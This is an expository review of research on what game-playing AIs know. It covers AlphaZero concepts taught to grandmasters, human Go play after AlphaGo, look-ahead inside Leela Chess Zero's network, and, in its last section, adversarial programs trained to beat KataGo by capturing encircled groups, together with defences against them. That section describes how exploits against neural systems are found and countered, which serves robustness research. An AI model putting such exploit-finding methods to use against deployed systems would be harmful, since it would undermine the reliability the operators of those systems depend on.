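The main weakness in this evidence is that a probe for a human concept cannot find a concept that people lack. Even if most of what AlphaZero knows were unfamiliar to people, these experiments would still have found king safety and mobility. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) therefore looked directly for unfamiliar concepts. It reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, and describes an attempt to teach four grandmasters some of the ideas behind them.

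## Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) worked back from AlphaZero's moves to the ideas that might lie behind them, looking for ones that nobody has named. They then showed examples to four of the world's best players and tested whether the players could apply the ideas. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, includes some details missing from the journal version.

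### Working back from moves to concepts

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They look for a direction in the network's activations, as a probe does, but use AlphaZero's tree search instead of human labels. If the line of play the search chooses leads to positions with more of some property than the rejected lines do, that property may help explain the choice.

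For each starting position, the researchers recorded the network's activations along the chosen line and along a line that the search rated lower. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that gives a higher weighted sum at every step of the chosen line:

v · z(chosen, step t) > v · z(rejected, step t)

Here z is the list of activations at one layer. Many lists of weights satisfy this condition, so the method penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. For example, suppose a layer had three activations instead of 16,384.

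| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |

The first activation is higher on the chosen line at both steps, while the second is lower at step 1 and the third is lower at step 2. A weight on the first activation alone is therefore enough to score the chosen line higher at both steps. The candidate concept is whatever that activation responds to.

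A direction could fit one pair of lines by chance, so Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line with several rejected ones, which branched off at different moves. They ignored pairs in which the search rated both lines about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. They also picked starting positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Both versions were strong, so the network learned the ideas that separate them late in training, and those ideas are unlikely to be elementary.

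### Which concepts survived

Many of the directions found this way are useless, for instance because they fit only a single position, so the researchers kept a concept only if a weaker network could learn it from examples. For each concept, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line fitted the direction. The weaker network, or student, was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained the student to match the final version's policy output on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

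After 50 passes through a small set of examples, one student reached a level on the concept that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less on the concept. They also improved less on random positions, so some of the benefit of training on a concept was general.

The remaining concepts also had to be new to people. To see where new concepts might be, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from grandmasters' games. They compared the rank of the two sets of activations. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. For example, if a third number is always the sum of the first two, the three numbers have rank 2. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In the layer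 that produces the policy output, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The boards had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so the difference doesn't come from AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

The researchers therefore searched for concepts in these two layers. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of main directions in human games. They kept the concept if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match for every number of directions they tried. This eliminated 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first test. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

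These comparisons show that AlphaZero's games express the concepts better than human games do, but not that people lack the concepts. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely use it, because it seems too risky against a real opponent or because opponents avoid the positions where it works. The extra 412 directions in layer 19 are also not 412 extra ideas, since a faint direction adds as much to the rank as a strong one.

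### The lessons

The four grandmasters were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all had held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

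Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the second phase. They worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A puzzle counted as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
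| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16. Together, the players improved from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

In one puzzle, White has to find a good square for a bishop. The grandmaster put it on a natural square near the centre (9.Be3 in chess notation). AlphaZero first moves it further forward (9.Bg5), where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn on the edge of the board one square. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but Black's pawn move has left Black's king easier to attack. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the values beginners learn. White still stands better because Black's king is exposed. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

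In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and afterwards called the plan useful but "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

Other lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance (33.g4) in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its pawn advance (18.a4) in another puzzle afterward. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking as one possible reason for such results. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

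### Did the lessons cause the improvement?

With four puzzles per concept, scores can easily change by chance. If the lessons had no effect and scores were as likely to fall as to rise, at least eight of ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much the average could vary by chance) of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. But that standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 across 13 concepts, the standard error can't be much below 0.3. The gain is still more than chance would usually produce, but the evidence is weaker than reported. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

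The study also had no human control group, which is a bigger problem. The comparison with random positions involved only the student networks. All four grandmasters were taught the concepts, so nobody knows how much they would have improved from an hour of difficult puzzles alone. They may also have learned something simpler than the concepts, such as to distrust the obvious move after seeing a dozen surprising solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with professionals, who routinely look for surprising moves. A control group could settle the question by studying equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts in the final test.

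Another limitation is that the researchers scored the puzzles by agreement with AlphaZero. This is a reasonable measure of whether players learned its ideas, but not of whether their chess improved. A player who found a different but equally good move would get no credit, while one who learned to imitate AlphaZero's style would get credit even when this brought no advantage.

Researchers in "ultra-strong machine learning" set a stricter standard. What a machine communicates must help people do better than they would by studying the examples alone. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applied this standard to a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Participants trained on electrical circuits by themselves, with explanations that a language model had helped generate, or with short explanations by experts. They then worked on two other kinds of problem with a similar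 structure. The study concludes that the machine-generated explanations are not yet enough to teach the strategy.

Teaching worked better in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), which used a task much simpler than grandmaster chess. Each generation of participants learned the task from the one before. In some groups, the first generation could also watch machine players, which had found a strategy that involved deliberately accepting losses, while control groups learned only from people. The first generation earned about 405 points more in the groups with machines than in the control groups. Four generations later, when nobody was learning directly from a machine, the advantage was still about 229 points. People can therefore learn an unfamiliar strategy from a machine and pass it on, at least when the task is simple.

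### Unfamiliar weights or unfamiliar ideas?

Schut and colleagues suggest that people have stronger expectations than AlphaZero about which concepts matter in which positions, rather than concluding that AlphaZero thinks in terms people could never grasp. People learn to develop their pieces, control the centre, protect the king and avoid giving up a queen for less. These rules usually help, but the winning plan in the bishop puzzle goes against the last one. AlphaZero also puts less weight on material and seems to switch its play more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one position, most players would continue attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the far side, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

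On this view, the elements of AlphaZero's plans are mostly familiar. Provoking a pawn move and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them in that position is new. Schut and colleagues found that the concept behind the bishop puzzle is related to the known concepts of space (how much of the board a side controls) and recapturing pieces. But they could not say exactly what the concept's examples have in common, so it may not be simply a combination of human ideas.

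The researchers also suggest that AlphaZero and people have different aims. AlphaZero learned to play as well as possible against itself, whereas a person may choose a move because the opponent is tired or short of time. The preprint describes one move that leads to a draw as "practically wrong", which players say of a move that is sound in theory but a poor choice in a real game. Some of the disagreement between grandmasters and AlphaZero may therefore not be about chess ideas.

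AlphaZero would differ much more from people if it used concepts that no person could hold, perhaps because they depend on too many features to keep track of at once. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts they improved on, people can hold those concepts. They came from late layers of AlphaZero's network, so the result also counts against assuming that everything deep in a chess network is alien, as Lomasov and colleagues suggest about their own network. However, the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the first filter removed nearly everything that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples. If AlphaZero has concepts that people can't learn, they are more likely to be among the 97.6% that the filter removed than among the 13 that the players studied.

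It is also unclear whether the players learned AlphaZero's concepts or only rules that led to some of the same moves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes asking people to predict whether, or how strongly, a machine's concept applies to new positions. The grandmasters made no such predictions. Every test puzzle was an example of a concept they had studied, so they never had to recognise a position where the concept would fail. This matters in the bishop puzzle, where one pawn determines whether the queen sacrifice wins or loses.

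*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the strongest test of a machine's discovery is whether people it has taught can solve problems they couldn't solve before, but warns that language models' explanations can be persuasive and still misleading. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the players lines from AlphaZero's actual search, with no explanation in words. The players may have misunderstood why the moves worked, but the study material accurately showed what the program had searched.

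### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides a much larger sample of people learning from machines, though nobody planned the lessons. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, looking at the first 60 moves of each game. Each move was scored using KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. If KataGo gives its own choice a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100.

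By this measure, professional play changed little for 66 years and then improved markedly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their records. That move should come later as the records grow, and for decades it did, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

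New moves also became almost as good as other moves. Before the strong programs arrived, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, leaving new moves only 0.09 points worse.

Memorising the programs' moves is unlikely to explain all of the professionals' improvement. About 40% of all the moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues removed these, the rest showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. It rose too for replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. Human play still became more original when the researchers added 600,000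 moves from games between programs to the records, as if they had been played before 2016. However, players could have learned general habits from the programs without understanding the reasons for them.

The study compares play before and after a date, so it can't by itself show that the programs caused the change. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence, from Korean professionals who had no access to the new programs during military service. Their play did not improve significantly, while that of their peers with access did. These soldiers are close to the control group that the chess study lacked, although they may also have had less time to practise. The review also reports that quality began to rise when a free program appeared in early 2017, and that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

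*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Go programs became standard study tools. Professionals had years to work with them, whereas the grandmasters had an hour. The Go results are therefore stronger evidence that experts can learn from superhuman programs, but weaker evidence about what they learn, because nobody isolated and tested a particular concept.

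In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked at one possible answer, which is how much of the board players leave unsettled. They used KataGo to predict who would end up with each point, placed an extra stone at random, and recorded how the predictions changed. Two groups or areas are linked if the same stone affects both. The researchers combined all the links into one number, called tension, which is high when a single move could affect many parts of the board at once.

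Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019 before settling above its earlier level. Players' general improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, since among today's players tension falls as skill rises. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to learning from computers. They link its start to the programs of the time, but those programs were still far weaker than professionals, so players may have begun to change for other reasons. AlphaGo's successors probably strengthened an existing trend.

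A small gap remains between professionals and the best programs. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people settle weak groups early because they can hold only so much in mind, a limit that programs do not share. Consistent with this explanation, people make more and more mistakes through the late middle game of balanced games as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals now leave almost as much unsettled as the programs do, but they have more trouble with the resulting positions.

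## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead inside a network

AlphaZero's tree search examines future positions one at a time, so the program as a whole clearly looks ahead. It is harder to tell whether its neural network also does. The network turns a position into move probabilities in a single pass through its layers. It might do this only by recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or it might also work out future moves.

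Researchers have studied this question most closely in Leela Chess Zero, a freely available program that learns much as AlphaZero does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) left out the program's search and examined its network alone. The network still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. A move's score depends only on the final lists for the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve, so they looked for it there.

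### Choosing positions that need calculation

A network can play many good moves by rule of thumb, so the researchers looked for positions where that was unlikely to work. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line for both sides. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve. They also discarded every puzzle the full network got wrong, because the researchers would not have known which line to look for inside it. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

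In one of them, White puts a knight on g6 with check. Black has to take it with the pawn from the h-file, which opens that file, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The sacrifice is pointless without the rook move, so a player who calculates would need to see that move before choosing the sacrifice.

This filtering favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. The evidence for look-ahead is weaker in the other 17%.

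### Evidence that the network uses future moves

For activation patching, the researchers needed an altered copy of each position, with one piece added, removed or moved. They generated many random changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. A simple rule of thumb would tend to miss such a change. They then patched one square and one layer at a time.

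The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the square where the follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) in the middle layers, and the square where the first move lands in the late layers. Patching the follow-up square at layer 10 had an average effect that would lower the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, the average effect would lower it only to 37%.

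Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. A head has 4,096 weights, which set how much information passes between each pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the weight between these two squares to zero had an effect large enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

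The researchers identified 78 other heads, out of 360 in the network, that mostly link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. If the follow-up puts a rook on some square, the rook heads could pass on information about what it would attack from there. To test this, they stopped the heads for the piece that lands on the follow-up's square from carrying information out of that square. In 60% of the puzzles whose lines continue beyond the follow-up, the damage was again enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the best evidence that the network works out consequences, because the damage depends on which piece would be on the square two moves later.

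Finally, a probe given the first move's landing square identified the follow-up move's landing square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random weights.

Together, these results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions, but they don't show how often it does so in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it always does. They studied one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines. They also don't give an exact description of the algorithm. They were unsure why patching the square of the opponent's reply had so little effect, but suggest that the reply may usually be obvious.

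### Longer and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, which the paper counts as the fifth and seventh because it includes the opponent's moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves and detected the fourth only weakly.

The head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves. It was most active when the opponent captured a piece on one square and the player then moved to a different square, whether at the start of the line or later. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head mattered more in other lines.

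Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions, to which the network gave similar probabilities. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This would be expected if the network compares the two lines, since spoiling the end of one makes the other relatively better.

Cruz concedes that these experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The head's response to one type of exchange does look like pattern matching, but the pattern consists of moves not yet played, and the network uses it to choose the present move. In this dispute, that counts as look-ahead, though a narrow kind that is nothing like searching every possibility.

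### Reading the network layer by layer

Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) tracked the same network's choice of move from layer to layer. To see which move ranks highest after a given layer, they cancelled everything the later layers would add and fed the result to the policy output. They numbered the layers from 0 to 14, so the reading after layer 13 is the last one before the final output.

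Middle layers don't normally produce moves, so these readings could have been meaningless. To check, the researchers had the cut-off versions of the network play each other. The version that stops after layer 0 was rated 609. Ratings rose to 993 after layer 5, hardly changed until layer 10, then climbed to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The moves read from the middle layers therefore make some sense, but much of the network's strength comes from the last few layers.

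In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the most probable move after layer 0 is a queen check, at 40%. After layer 4, it is a rook move that attacks Black's queen, at 69%. The sacrifice becomes the most probable move after layer 9, at only 15%, then reaches 53% after layer 12, falls to 33%, and ends at 71%.

### Correct moves that disappear

Sometimes the network ranks the right move first in a middle layer but ends up choosing another. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions "forgotten puzzles". The network solved 88.6% of an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, and the figures they report imply that about 450 of its 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles.

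The researchers applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to a larger collection and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles to compare with 23,601 solved ones. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once that move's position was on the board, so the network could finish these combinations even though it would not start them.

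In the ordinary set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved puzzles. In the larger collection, most of the forgotten solutions are checks, captures or both, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaces them with a quiet move.

The right move might have led in a middle layer by luck, especially since the early layers tend to favour captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The follow-up's square was again unusually important, and probes could identify the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They also took the forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still led after layer 13. When they cut the one weight in the layer-12 head, the right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles. Look-ahead therefore contributes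 to these solutions, but the right move kept its lead without that link in the other 70%, so other routes or simpler rules of thumb must also support it.

### A mate in two

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can take a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check. Black can then checkmate on the next move, whatever White replies. The network instead moves its queen back to c8. The table gives the probabilities of both moves and of another quiet queen move, to d7.

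| Reading | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| After layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| After layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

After layer 0, three other queen captures, all of them losing, share most of the probability that the winning move doesn't have, so its 45.7% is not a sign of calculation. The jump between layers 11 and 12 is more interesting, because layer 12 contains the head that carries information back from the follow-up. Cutting that head's one relevant weight lowers the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even this small final probability depends partly on look-ahead.

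When the researchers ran the network on the position after the capture, its value output gave Black a 99.8% chance of winning. After the queen's retreat to c8, which was the network's choice, it gave Black a 98.9% chance of losing. Across the forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's own choice 97.0% of the time.

This comparison requires a fresh run of the network on each new position, where the winning line is already one move shorter. In the original position, with the mate available, the value output gave Black a 96.0% chance of losing, so it also failed to detect the win. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the network had found the win but not used it.

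### A learned preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour cautious moves. They tested this with terms from Stockfish's old evaluation formula, such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they multiplied the probability of every legal move by the change the move would make to a term, and summed the results. For example, if a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 40, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

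The researchers then steered the network after layer 13, pushing its activations so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They had calculated the direction of the push from ordinary positions, without using any puzzles. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the ordinary set, they chose the strength of the push using half the puzzles and tested it on the other half, where it raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

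The steering result is strong evidence that caution contributes to these failures, but weaker evidence that caution is the only thing keeping the network from playing a solution it has already found, because steering also led the network to solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles tend to have bold solutions, so making the network bolder should help with some of them whether or not it had already found the answer. Steering also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had been getting right. Sandmann and colleagues have not worked out how the network implements its caution, and they steered only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in several others.

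Caution usually helps, since a player who gives up a queen for less valuable material normally loses. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranks the right move first just before the last step of the final layer, so that step does much of the harm. Yet the final layer also raises the network's rating by about 600 points.

Positions like these probably never came up in training. The network learned from ordinary games that safe moves are better, and it applies that lesson where it doesn't hold. If these positions had come up, training would have rewarded the right answer. Leela's policy output, like AlphaZero's, learns from the visits in a tree search, and when the researchers ran the same kind of search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the right move.

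### What this means for deduction

A mate in two is one of the few situations in chess where deduction can settle which move to play. Someone who has deduced the mate has no reason to weigh it against a general preference for safety, even if it requires giving up the queen, which is usually a mistake. In Leela's network, the look-ahead result is one of many influences on a move's score, and a learned preference can outweigh it.

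No one has shown that the look-ahead amounts to deduction, either. To prove that a mate is forced, a player has to consider every reply. The experiments show the network following a promising line and sometimes comparing two, but they don't show it checking all the opponent's replies. Patching the squares of those replies had little effect even in the longer puzzles, although probes could read some information about them. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the network proved anything. It may have followed the right line, and its learned preferences may have happened to agree.

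People can also calculate a winning sacrifice and then distrust it. Doubting a line that gives up the queen is often reasonable for a player who knows they overlook replies. But a player with time to spare can go through the line again, which the network cannot do in a single pass. Once the player has confirmed a mate in two, they have no reason to play anything else.

The complete Leela program can check its moves with a tree search. With enough search it finds the forgotten moves, but it needs more search than it would if it used the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer. The network alone has no tree search, so the fairest human comparison is a player who has to move at a glance. Sandmann and colleagues did not test people on these puzzles, so it is unknown whether such players tend to see the same sacrifices and reject them.

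### Networks that imitate players of different strengths

The Maia networks learn to predict the moves that people play, including mistakes, and they take a player's rating as an input. Researchers can therefore make the same network play like a beginner or an expert without changing its weights. In September 2026, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reported how the rating input affects Maia-3, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads each.

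The study switched off each head one at a time, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the score of a given move changed. It then calculated the average layer of the heads, weighted by their effects. For example, if the heads in layer 2 had a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 had a total effect of 1, the average would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. For the same kind of attack by a pawn, bishop or rook, it moved a little over half a layer deeper. For all four pieces, the average rose at each of the 18 steps in rating.

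The shift to deeper layers does not show that the network looks further ahead in the game, because a deeper layer is only a later stage of its computation, although the study notes a resemblance to the finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. If the shift reflected longer calculation, it should have been larger for longer puzzles, but it was about the same for mates in one, two and three. The average also moved deeper for quiet moves and even for blunders.

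Setting a lower rating doesn't seem to remove chess knowledge from such a network either. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied an earlier model, Maia-2, in positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating. The researchers then retrained only the output layer to choose the best move. At the lowest ratings, the network's accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

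As with the forgotten puzzles, Maia-2's activations contained information that could have led to a better move. But Maia-2 plays badly at low ratings because it learned to imitate weak players, whereas Leela was trained only to play well. Jiao and colleagues caution that retraining the output layer shows what such a layer could do with the activations, but doesn't show where the original network goes wrong. The rating enters Maia-2 earlier, in its attention layers, and the original output layer is the same for every rating.

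## A superhuman Go program that misjudges encircled stones

Leela's network sometimes abandons a winning move that it had ranked first. KataGo, which researchers used to score professionals' Go moves, has a more surprising weakness. It plays far better than any person, but an opponent who knows how can make it lose a huge group of stones that a beginner would have saved.

### Groups, liberties and capture

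Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last one takes the whole group off the board. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. The player whose stones occupy or surround more of the board at the end wins.

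Players can often see captures like this many moves ahead, so they stop adding stones around a group once they think its fate is settled. A player who misjudges which groups are safe can lose the game.

### A rival trained against one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played against fixed copies of KataGo rather than itself. It played about a million games, starting against early, weak versions. When it searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

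An earlier rival program won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too soon, ending the game while the rival was ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and trained a new rival. The new rival used a different method, which also worked against KataGo without the restriction.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the rival |
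|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than the best human players with a little over 128 simulations per move. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The rival program is otherwise bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's ranking.

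The rival program wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones, then capturing it. In one game that the researchers analysed, KataGo played Black and estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The rival, playing White, set up a small, apparently lost group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded the group, and the surrounding black stones joined into a ring. From move 74, White slowly built a wall outside the ring, leaving it between that wall and the white group inside. KataGo could have saved the ring until White's move 189, and the researchers think someone who had played for only a few months might have seen how. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring. In such games, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

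The rival also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People transferred the method more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the rival's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo that somebody else had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Others have since used the same idea against several more programs. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on one memorised sequence of moves, and a person can learn to exploit it.

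### Where the misjudgement may come from

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested to Wang and colleagues that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once. On this account, information about a group passes through the network from each point to its neighbours. In a group with ends, the information runs out of new stones to reach, but in a ring it returns to where it started, and the network has no way to detect the repetition. If the ring had three liberties, the count would reach six after two circuits and nine after three, so the network would rate a group in danger of capture as very safe.

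Part of this is well supported. The researchers made pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two, so that the ring is closed in one and broken in the other. In the clearest pair, both positions have the same score, the same best next moves, and the same liberties and fate for every group, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluate them very differently. The closed loop must be causing the difference, because almost nothing else has changed.

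The evidence about the network's inner workings is weaker. Each layer of KataGo's network holds a few hundred board-sized grids of activations. In layer 26, two or three of these grids differed across the whole board between a closed ring and a broken one. The same grids differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions. They showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken in both positions. However, Wang and colleagues didn't switch these grids off or patch them to see whether the evaluation changed, and they think the error may begin in earlier layers. These measurements don't show that the network counts liberties twice.

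An ordinary algorithm calculates liberty counts and supplies them to KataGo's network as part of its input, which also complicates Wu's account. If the network does overcount, it does so despite receiving better information, perhaps because it judges a group's long-term safety by a separate process.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. Wu spent hours manually adding examples of the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original rival lost all 400 games to the new network at 1,600 simulations per move. But after further training, the rival won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations per move, again by capturing a ring.

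Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a new rival against each. The first was KataGo's own defence, a network from May 2024 that had received much more of this training. The second was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained partly on games against the latest rival, which then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that it might learn a local test of safety that fails on large groups. A transformer can connect distant points directly, so the researchers trained one from scratch by self-play until it played at about the level of top professionals.

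The table gives the results when the defended program ran 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defence | Won by the new rival | Computing used to train the rival, relative to the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high mainly because the transformer had a short training run. All three rivals won by capturing rings.

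After the defences were added, the original rival could no longer beat the networks that had trained against it, and finding a new attack took more work. But the protection was narrow. The new rings differ in size, position and what lies inside them, and KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. In every version they illustrate, the player with the ring can capture the small group inside it first.

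Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games against a network from December 2023 at 512 simulations, and did worse when KataGo searched more. Another attacker, which captured unusually complicated rings, won 81% at 512 simulations against the program from the arms race but only 4% at 4,096. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, suggests that such attacks work by putting the disaster too many moves ahead for the network to detect. The drop in win rates with more search fits that explanation, but the simpler rings fit it less well because they still worked at 65,536 simulations.

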